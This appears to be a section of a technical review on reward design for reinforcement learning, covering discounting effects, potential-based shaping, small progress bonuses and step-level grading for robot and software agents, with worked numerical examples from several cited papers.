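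Rewarding changes in progress isn't always enough. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that with discounting, the total reward depends on how much progress the robot holds over time as well as on where it finishes. With a discount factor of 0.97, a robot that gets the drawer 90% closed on the fifth step and stops earns 0.9 × 0.97⁴ = 0.80. A careful robot that makes no progress until it closes the drawer completely on the fifteenth step earns 0.97¹⁴ = 0.65. The paper calls this the "semantic trap". The first robot would still earn another 0.10 by finishing, but this may not be worth the risk if a failed push could knock the drawer open.

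The third rule is potential-based reward shaping:

shaping reward = γ × progress after the step − progress before the step

*Event2Reward* (2026) adds this shaping term to a reward for success and counts progress as zero once the attempt has ended. Over a whole attempt, the discounted terms then cancel in pairs, leaving only the starting progress with a minus sign. Every attempt from the same start therefore gets the same total from shaping, and only the success reward can make one attempt score higher than another. This holds even when the judge's estimates are wrong, as long as the estimate after one step is reused as the estimate before the next. Wrong estimates can still mislead the policy along the way, and *Event2Reward* stresses that estimates need to fall when the robot undoes its own work.

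*AtomicRL* (2026) applies reward shaping to discrete progress levels. It gives no shaping reward on the last step, so the total still includes some reward for late progress, but it reduces the weight of shaping as training continues.

Another approach is to reward partial progress explicitly but keep that reward small. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, adds a progress reward of up to λ = 0.25 to a reward of 1 for passing. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so a failing attempt always earns less than a passing one. However, a policy that passes less often can still earn more on average. A policy that passes half the time and otherwise almost finishes averages about 0.75, while one that passes 58% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.725. *Tev* calculates that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage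 points.

As with any small bonus, the low weight gives no protection when every attempt in a group fails. *Tev* considers this safe because it measures progress exactly, against the correct final state. A judge's estimate of progress is not guaranteed to be exact.

### Software agents

*SeekJudge* (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a computer, on tasks in the presentation program Impress. The model succeeded on 33.6% of test tasks when trained with a continuous score for each attempt, and on 38.8% when training also used grades for individual steps. The second result was the best in a comparison that included a pass/fail reward, but the gain came from adding step grades, so it doesn't show that a continuous score is better than pass/fail.

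Software tests already give coding agents a pass/fail reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) added a continuous score from a trained reward model, which raised success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by 3 percentage points. The score added a second assessment of the code as well as finer steps, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the finer scale.

*CM2* (2026) argues for pass/fail judgments when training agents that use tools over several turns, because normalisation can amplify the noise in open-ended scores. It splits each turn into several pass/fail items, so the agent can still get partial credit.

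Scoring each step can also mislead training when it compares different kinds of action. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so a judge gives purchases low scores and searches high ones. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) found that comparing all steps with one average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Suppose eight searches score 0.7 each, a wrong purchase scores 0.1 and a better one scores 0.5. The average is 0.62, so training discourages even the better purchase. The paper instead compares each step only with others of its kind. The two purchases average 0.3, so the better one gets an advantage of 0.2.
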